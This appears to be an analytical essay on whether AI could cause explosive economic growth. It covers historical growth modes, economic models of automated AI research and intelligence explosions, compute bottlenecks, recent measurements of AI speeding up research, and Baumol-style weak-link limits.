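A rise in growth from 3% to 30% a year would have precedents, because growth has risen tenfold before. Davidson reports that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides this history into periods of steady exponential growth and fits three of them to estimates of world output over two million years.

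| Period | Output doubles every | Became dominant | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | Over 9.2 by 2000 |

These figures come from the revision of May 2000. The curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for a single hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. In each period, the economy grew over a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

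In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson cites a median forecast from his 1998 work that, if the pattern continued, another period would begin around 2025, with world output doubling every one to two years. He noted that cheap computers were also expected to match the brain at roughly that time.

The shift had not happened by December 2026. Trammell and Korinek found no sign in data up to 2025 that growth was even rising. Missing Hanson's median date by a year or two proves little, since he thought a later date was as likely as an earlier one. But his method gave widely different dates. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online post from June 1998, he said the shift might come within about 50 years and lead to a doubling time of anywhere from one month to four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published the same month, he used a different model and put the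 shift about a century and a half away. In the 2000 revision, the dates ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on which earlier period he used for comparison.

The table fails more clearly in its estimate that industry would become the dominant mode in 2020, with a doubling time of 6.3 years. That implied world growth of about 5.5% and still rising around 2020, but actual growth has been closer to 3%. Hanson had warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates, but this growth rate was wrong too.

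Two transitions are too few for us to predict whether or when another will come. But they show that a long period of steady growth can end, so a century of 2% growth is not strong evidence that growth can never be much faster.

### The loop that broke

Davidson offers an explanation for the acceleration, which is more useful for forecasting than a curve. For most of history, people who produced more food raised more children. A larger population had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Everyone can use the same idea at once. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and fields can therefore produce twice as much using existing methods, and more than that with better ones. As long as extra output led to extra people, growth kept speeding up.

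From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. More output no longer led to more people, which broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating, as this account predicts. If AI could do people's work, more output could again expand the workforce, because a company can build machines as fast as it can afford them. These machines might also speed up research, but even if they didn't, the supply of labour would no longer depend on births.

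Some evidence supports the loop. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. But this is only five cases, and regions with more people also differed in climate, crops and animals.

Davidson also considers whether growth stopped accelerating because new ideas became much harder to find. Several growth models suggest growth would have kept accelerating despite this if higher output had kept leading to a larger population. He accepts that the cause remains uncertain.

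Many economic historians favour a different view, in which one big change around the Industrial Revolution raised growth and there was no steady acceleration before it. The discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the difference with an equation:

growth rate = s × output^B

Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. One participant had estimated B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, which would make growth 3.5 times as fast whenever output increases tenfold. But the same model, using only data up to 1700, gave about a 10% chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. An outcome with a 10% chance is only weak evidence of a sudden change.

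There are no records of world output from 5000 BC. The economic historian Brad De Long calculated the early figures that Hanson uses from population estimates, assuming a simple relationship between population growth and income. For the earliest periods, Hanson replaced De Long's population figures with estimates that rely partly on genetic evidence. Because the ancient part of the output curve is derived from population estimates, it cannot show whether people were becoming more productive. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on early eras "pretty poor".

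The case for faster growth does not depend on settling this argument, because Trammell and Korinek's result requires only machines that can do the work and pay for themselves quickly. The historical record is mainly useful for answering the objection that growth this fast is unthinkable.

The economist Matt Clancy raises a better historical objection in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. He points out that machines took over work from dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, yet US growth stayed at around 2%. Besiroglu replies that each of those machines replaced a small part of production and required companies to reorganise around it, whereas AI with general ability could take over many jobs at once. That is a real difference, but only if AI becomes general and reliable enough to fit into existing jobs without much reorganisation.

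### Three ways to reach 30% growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for and against AI causing explosive growth. They call growth explosive if world output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak, which excludes recoveries from disasters. They identify three possible drivers, any of which could be enough to cause it.

The driver they find most persuasive is the old feedback loop in which more output supports more workers, who produce more ideas, which raise output again, but with AI in place of people. The loop works even if ideas get harder to find, as long as returns to capital and AI labour together do not diminish too quickly. They estimate that doubling both must raise output by at least 60% for this to happen.

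Another driver is fast growth in the number of AI workers, with no new ideas at all. In their model of this case, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. They take 10^15 operations a second as their best guess for the brain and calculate that hardware to match it costs about $15,000. The economy then has to save 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country. If about 30% of the machines wore out each year, it would need to save 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

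The result depends heavily on how much an AI worker costs. If one needed 10^16 operations a second, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Giving each worker a robot body also raises the cost. The industrial robots that Erdil and Besiroglu mention cost about $100,000 each, and adding that to the $15,000 raises the required saving rate to 83%. That rate is too pessimistic, because many jobs need no body, a robot can work day and night, and hardware gets cheaper. Still, their calculation supports explosive growth much better for an economy of computers than for one of robots.

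The number of AI workers would start small compared with the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. The computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months, and at that pace there would be as many virtual researchers as human workers in about seven years.

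The remaining driver is a one-time jump in output from automating many tasks within a short period. Suppose that a fraction f of tasks still needs people, that the other tasks become almost free, and that displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a tenth of tasks left and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Over ten years, that would mean growth of 58% a year, but over fifty years it would be less than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because it treats automated work as unlimited when the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

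### Regulation, scarce resources and human-made goods

Governments could limit large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or use copyright law to keep data away from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and better software would keep making restrictions harder to enforce. They expect controls to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also note that Britain tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving, but its industrial technology spread abroad anyway.

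The British example shows that it is hard to keep a technology from foreigners who want it, but it is weaker evidence about whether voters will let machines replace them at home. The argument from competition between countries is stronger, because one permissive country might be enough to speed up world growth. If a country with 5% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce half of the world's output within 13 years. But it would need to import materials and sell its products on a huge scale, and other governments could refuse to trade.

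Scarce resources will stop growth eventually, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this will happen soon enough to matter. They estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold. Even if output could grow only as fast as built-up land, growth of 30% a year could continue for 16 years.

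That calculation assumes building on every farm and forest, so the room for expansion without taller buildings is much smaller. How quickly supply can grow is a more serious problem than the total amount available. Trammell and Korinek note that companies find it much harder to replace energy with other inputs in the short run than over many years. Mines and power plants take years to build, and an economy doubling every two or three years would need them much sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China has sustained growth of 10% a year, and reached about 15% at its fastest, without AI. They allowed for a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times as fast, because births had already become a bottleneck since the farming era. They then lowered this figure because returns in today's economy seem to be well above the minimum their argument needs.

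People may also prefer to get some goods and services from other people. Chess programs beat every human player, yet fans still watch human tournaments. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as work that people might keep. Such preferences need not slow growth much. When Hanson kept a few jobs for people in his model, output still doubled every 27 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that demand for human-made goods would prevent explosive growth. They think people would insist on human work for perhaps 5–10% of today's tasks, which would let output rise more than a thousandfold. Even if people insisted on it for a quarter of tasks, and other goods were poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of one third), output could rise eightfold. But an eightfold rise means 30% annual growth only if it happens within eight years. Whether growth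 is explosive therefore depends on how hard the human tasks are to replace and how quickly everything else is automated.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and rate each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Yet they put the overall chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI can do most or all human work. These judgments are compatible, because nine independent objections that each had a 7% or 8% chance of preventing explosive growth would together have about an even chance of doing so. In practice the objections are related, since several depend on the same elasticity.

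The debate used a stricter definition, which required the fast growth to last at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third if AI could replace all human labour. All these figures assume that AI can do nearly everything people do, so the overall chance of explosive growth must be lower.

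## Could automated research make growth keep accelerating?

Machines that took over production could raise growth even if nobody invented anything new. For growth to keep accelerating after that, technology would probably have to improve faster and faster. AI research matters most for this, because AI that improves AI adds to the workforce making the improvements.

### The research equation

Let S be the level of some technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that a fixed team of researchers works on it. Economists often describe the team's progress with an equation like

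dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where β measures how much harder each advance is than the last. The growth rate is S^(−β). If β is zero, growth is exponential. If β is above zero, growth slows as the technology improves, although S never stops rising. If β is below zero, each advance makes the next one easier, and S reaches infinity at a finite date. The table shows how many years successive doublings take if S starts at 1.

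| β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (explosion) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0 (exponential) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 (slowing) | 0.83 | 1.17 | 3.3 | 18.7 |

When AI does the research, the team is no longer fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. This multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by S, which has the same effect as lowering β by 1. If AI does only a share f of the research, β falls by roughly f. The feedback therefore produces an explosion if f is greater than β.

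Even full automation of AI research may not make progress accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but his argument shows only that S would keep rising, which is true in every row of the table. In the bottom row, each machine still designs a better one, yet the tenth doubling takes 23 times as long as the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

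### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared research effort with its results. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but growth had not sped up. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

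Each time a technology doubles, researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep it improving at the same rate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a β of about 3.1 for the whole economy, 0.2 for computer hardware and 1 for software.

| Field | β | Research effort needed after each doubling | Share AI must do for the field to accelerate by itself |
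|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times | Over 20% |
| Software | 1 | 2 times | Over 100% |
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times | Over 310% |

Hardware has the lowest β even though chip research needs many more people than it used to. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip made the next one only slightly harder, but there were about 21 doublings between the early 1970s and 2014. With a β of 0.2, that many doublings multiply the research effort needed by 2^(21 × 0.2), or about 18.

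Automation cannot exceed 100%, so on these figures technology in general could not drive its own acceleration. Software is on the borderline. If AI did all software research and the supply of computers stayed fixed, progress would remain exponential, and it would accelerate if β were slightly lower.

### How much research would AI have to do?

The fields also help one another. Better chips can run more artificial researchers, who can work on software as well as on chips. Higher output pays for more computers. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive, in the sense of hyperbolic, if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. A simplified version of their condition, which reproduces their main thresholds, is

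f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + 1.5 × f_A/β_A + f_Y > 1

Each term shows how much a 1% increase in AI labour eventually adds to AI labour by one route.

- f_S/β_S is the software route. AI does a share f_S of software research, and better software lets each computer run more AI workers.
- f_H/β_H is the hardware route, which works in the same way through better chips.
- 1.5 × f_A/β_A is the route through all other technology. Better technology raises output, which pays for more computers. The 1.5 is there because people also build more ordinary equipment as technology improves, if capital earns a third of income.
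- f_Y is the share of ordinary production that AI takes over. It raises output directly and so pays for more computers.

If the total is above 1, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one. With the β values above, the condition gives these thresholds:

| What AI automates | Calculation | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 1/5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 1/(1 + 5) | 17% |
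| The same share of everything | 1/(1 + 5 + 0.48 + 1) | 13% |

These shares are small mainly because hardware contributes 5 of the 7.48 in the last row. If chip research became harder as transistors neared their limits and its β rose to 0.5, the thresholds would rise to 50%, 33% and 22%.

Crossing a threshold also does not guarantee fast growth. If AI did 21% of hardware research, a thousandfold improvement in chips would raise their growth rate by only 7%, since 1,000^0.01 is about 1.07. If AI did half the research, the same improvement would raise the growth rate eightfold.

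In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The equations then reach infinity within six years. Under the simplified condition, software contributes exactly 1 and the other sectors add 0.32, so the small amount of automation outside software turns steady growth into an explosion. If software's β were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion.

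The six years begin when AI can do all software research, which it cannot do yet. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI cannot do would not prevent the explosion if automation advanced fast enough. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

Hardware has stronger feedback than software, so it is more likely to sustain acceleration eventually, but software could do so much sooner. A developer can start using better software almost immediately, while a new chip design has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI had automated the work: about 50% for software, 65%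 for chip design and 80% for chip production, where robots would build the factories. With all three loops together, the odds rise to about 90%. These estimates leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down.

### Would software be enough?

Whether software alone could sustain an acceleration depends on a number researchers call r. Forethought defines it as the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates after full automation. In the simple equation r is 1/β, and more generally it is λ/β, where λ is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1%. The value of λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

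Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones.

| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency at fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

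Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it. The difference between 1.07 and 1.4 also matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three fields of AI research and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, after software has improved a few hundredfold.

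With Tadepalli's r of 1.07 and the same β, each doubling would take 95% as long as the last. Progress would take about seven years to become ten times faster, and by then software would have improved about 100 trillion-fold. Software would almost certainly reach some limit before that. So an r only slightly above 1 might never produce an explosion, even though it meets the condition for one.

The estimates of r could easily be too high. They come from years in which compute grew quickly, so they may overstate researchers' contribution by including progress that needed larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest software gains depend on scale supports this concern. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, and growing compute would explain that result well. However, most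 of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and counting those would raise r.

### The need for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If AI multiplied their number by a million and the supply of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that whether automated research could make growth keep accelerating depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute.

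| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion from software alone |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (labour's share of research) is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is below zero |

If the elasticity is below 1, unlimited researchers can raise total research effort only up to a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the two inputs equally important at the start, the ceiling is twice the starting level. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could already have caused one.

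The condition in the middle row is also quite hard to meet. With Chan and colleagues' averages, labour's share would have to exceed 72% (1.01/1.40). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, the software loop would fall well short of that threshold.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If labour and compute could not replace each other, the share spent on researchers should have grown instead, to keep labour from becoming the bottleneck. Their estimate was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other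 easily.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which have been growing fast. Each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies have spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

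Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the wages and computer prices are informed guesses. The weakest assumption is that research always used a third as much compute as training. This ratio came from a report about OpenAI in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied it to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs they wanted to study, never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio would not distort the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

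Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this does not automatically remove the bottleneck. Developers use the same efficiency gains to train larger models, so the number of experiments they can run near that size stays the same. AI could help by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, researchers could run a thousand times as many. Scaling laws already make some of this possible. But the Transformer design saved far less compute in small models than in large ones, so researchers who ran only small tests could have badly underestimated its advantage.

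Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips are available. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can last three months or more. Developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training could shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either approach can help.

### More capable AI and cheaper AI

Most calculations of r treat software quality as a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

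Gains in AI capability cannot sustain growth without gains in efficiency. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. If only capability improves, AI can take on more and more tasks, but the laboratory has to spread the same AI workforce across them and never has more than 10,000 researchers' worth of labour. Ideas still get harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

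Efficiency gains alone can't keep growth accelerating for a different reason, which is that people still have to do the tasks AI can't. If AI can do half of the tasks and becomes almost free, research output rises at most sixfold, assuming Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Only AI that can do more of the tasks would raise these limits.

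Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI capability improves, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Software accounts for just under half of the growth in horizons, and compute for the rest.

The estimated returns to research are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Like r, each has to be above 1 for growth to keep accelerating. The return for efficiency is so close to that threshold because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion.

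The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. METR's latest results strengthen this finding. Tadepalli assumed that time horizons double every 131 days, but they now double about every 110. Using the newer figure would raise the return to capability to about 4 and leave the return to efficiency unchanged.

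The capability estimate is probably too high, because models fail half of the tasks that are as long as their time horizon, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research. The calculation also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so its 49% applies only if experiments are never the bottleneck.

### Explosions without infinity

The equations assume that every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, each new system has to be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that whether growth can reach infinity depends more on it than on the size of each improvement.

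Under the rule dS/dt = S², S reaches infinity after one unit of time if it starts at 1. If S instead grows in steps, with each generation adding S² to S, its first six levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. These levels rise faster than any exponential but are still finite after any finite number of steps. To reach infinity by a fixed date, AI would have to go through infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

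Solomonoff's idea that faster computers would speed up their own designers fits this pattern. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, the total time never exceeds four years. But the doubling time cannot keep shrinking if each generation needs a training run or a new chip.

Ord's result is a good reason not to take a predicted date of infinity literally, but it gives much less reason to expect slow progress. If each generation in the example took six months, S would still rise 3.3 million-fold in two and a half years. A fixed generation time does give people a chance to stop between generations, if they notice what is happening.

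### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, relies on implausible assumptions about growth. He thought such an extraordinary claim needed much stronger evidence than its defenders had offered. He gave three reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. He also argued that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance.

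Thorstad was right about the evidence available to Good and Chalmers, who had almost no measurements of how research effort turned into better AI. Researchers have since broken the claim into quantities they can estimate, and several estimates fall close to the threshold. An explosion remains uncertain, but it would not require returns to research far outside those observed.

The calculation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which β measures. In Bloom and colleagues' data, the number of human researchers grew by at most a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, current gains in efficiency could expand the AI research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, an increase that took the US research workforce seven decades. Whether this is enough to keep growth accelerating depends on r, so diminishing returns alone do not show that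 Thorstad is right.

Thorstad's objection about physical limits is correct in the long run, and Ord and Forethought both accept that any acceleration must end in an S-curve. But a limit a millionfold above today's level would still leave room for an explosion, so Thorstad would need evidence that the limit is near, for example only tenfold above today's level.

Bottlenecks are his strongest objection. The results on experiments conflict, so limited compute might stop the software loop almost immediately. The evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is also mostly theoretical.

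The objection about linear gains depends partly on the units used to measure capability, as with chess ratings. A steady rise of a few points on a capability scale can still accelerate growth if each point makes researchers productive enough. Cunningham and colleagues have estimated how large that increase in productivity would need to be.

### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI already does much of the routine work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

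If 26% were typical of all software research, the simplified condition above would require AI to do another 15% of hardware research before growth became explosive. But a share of one company's work is a rough substitute for the share in the model. The work AI has taken over may also have been easier than what is left. OpenAI's GPT-6, for instance, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

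The measured gains in speed are much smaller than the share of code written by AI might suggest. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview. The lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

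People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a good reason to discount the fourfold figure.

Gains in coding speed also don't account for time spent waiting for experiments, so a company's overall rate of progress is a better measure of how much AI speeds up research. In their timelines update, Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

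Cunningham and colleagues compare such gains with the level needed for acceleration to sustain itself without more people or compute. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the last factor about 6.5. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

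Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear productivity gain. If Anthropic's fourfold figure were accurate, productivity would have risen by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. If AI had instead made progress only 1.8 times as fast, and progress is proportional to research effort, the gain would be less than 4% per point.

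AI was therefore probably not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026. But the gain per point is likely to keep rising, because a model that can almost do a job helps much less than one that can. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it found the newer models far more useful. An average over the past two years could easily not show such a recent change.

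If AI did cross the threshold, the acceleration might still be brief. Suppose running a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the model would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to be most useful where it can check its results quickly, as in making existing software run faster, and less useful in inventing new model designs.

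A longer acceleration could also be confined to a few fields. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, programming and mathematics without getting better at work that has no quick test of success. Because economic growth depends on many skills that AI research doesn't need, AI research could speed up for years before the rest of the economy did.

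## Could the tasks that machines do badly hold growth down?

If AI became superb at programming and mathematics but stayed poor at nursing and plumbing, the economy would still need nurses and plumbers. Economists call indispensable tasks that improve slowly "weak links". Michael Kremer named his version of the idea after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however well the other parts worked.

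Each patient at a hypothetical clinic needs one hour of diagnosis and one hour of nursing, and any staff member can do either. Every ten years, AI halves the time diagnosis takes, while nursing never gets faster.

| Year | Minutes of diagnosis per patient | Patients per 100 staff hours | Growth a year over the past decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | – |
| 10 | 30 | 67 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 15 | 80 | 1.8% |
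| 30 | 7.5 | 89 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 3.75 | 94 | 0.6% |

Diagnosis gets about 7% faster every year, but growth in the number of patients the clinic treats falls towards zero. Staff who are no longer needed for diagnosis become nurses, so nursing takes up half of all staff time at the start and 94% after 40 years. Even instant diagnosis would only double the number of patients treated at the start.

The economist William Baumol described the same effect for whole economies in the 1960s. Employers in industries where productivity grows slowly have to raise wages to keep up with other industries, or their staff would leave, so what they sell becomes more expensive relative to other things. A growing share of spending then goes to the work that improves least, and overall growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

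### Making part of the economy infinitely productive

The clinic is an extreme case, because no amount of diagnosis can replace any nursing. Usually people can make do with slightly less of one thing if they have more of another, which means that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is above zero. Suppose that tasks with a share s of all spending produce a times as much as before, and the other tasks produce b times as much. With k = (1 − σ)/σ, total output is multiplied by

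(s × a^(−k) + (1 − s) × b^(−k))^(−1/k)

If σ is below 1, k is positive, so a^(−k) shrinks to zero as a goes to infinity. If the other tasks stay as they were (b = 1), this leaves

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output, and to cognitive work. About two thirds of US output goes to labour. They assume that half of this pays for work people could do remotely on a computer, so s is a third for cognitive work.

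| Elasticity σ | Output if software (2%) becomes infinitely productive | Output if a third of the economy does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.20 times | 38 times |
| 0.99 | 7.4 times | 3 × 10^17 times |

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by only 19% (they report 18%). A later essay by Jones, as described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), counts cognitive labour as half of all inputs and also finds that replacing all of it would raise output by 19%. With that share, the formula gives the same figure if the elasticity is 0.2.

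The result grows without limit as σ approaches 1. At exactly 1, making even the smallest task infinitely productive would make total output infinite. That is absurd for software, so Jones and Tonetti have good reason to choose a value below 1. But the formula doesn't determine how far below, and the gain from cognitive work rises from 19% at σ = 0.3 to more than 200% at σ = 0.75.

The 19% is also low for a reason unrelated to σ. The formula holds the other tasks fixed, which implies that everyone who used to do cognitive work now does nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs instead, and were as good at them as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double. Output would then rise by 48% with the same amount of capital as before, or by 138% if capital doubled as well. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a one-time jump gives 78%, because it spreads the displaced workers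 evenly over all the remaining tasks, including those that machines do now.

The software figure, by contrast, is low because it covers only tasks that software does now. The main effect of very cheap software would probably be to take over tasks that people do now. Jones and Tonetti's own study of the past suggests that most growth comes from such automation.

### How much past growth came from automation?

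Jones and Tonetti used official figures for US private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. They wanted to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that does not come from adding workers and capital. In private business it was 1.2% a year.

No official figures show when machines took over which tasks, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate this. For each sector, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did at ten-year intervals, and the average over all tasks gave the automated share. In private business, this share rose from 33%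 in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

The next step was to separate improvements in machines from improvements in people.

1. As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them. In the model this raises labour's productivity by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year.
2. Labour's productivity actually grew by 2.3% a year. That leaves −0.1% for people getting better at individual tasks and for all other sources of growth.
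3. Machines must therefore account for the rest. Capital earned 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people: −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2%.

A company switches a task to machines when the machines become as cheap as workers, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving while people hardly do.

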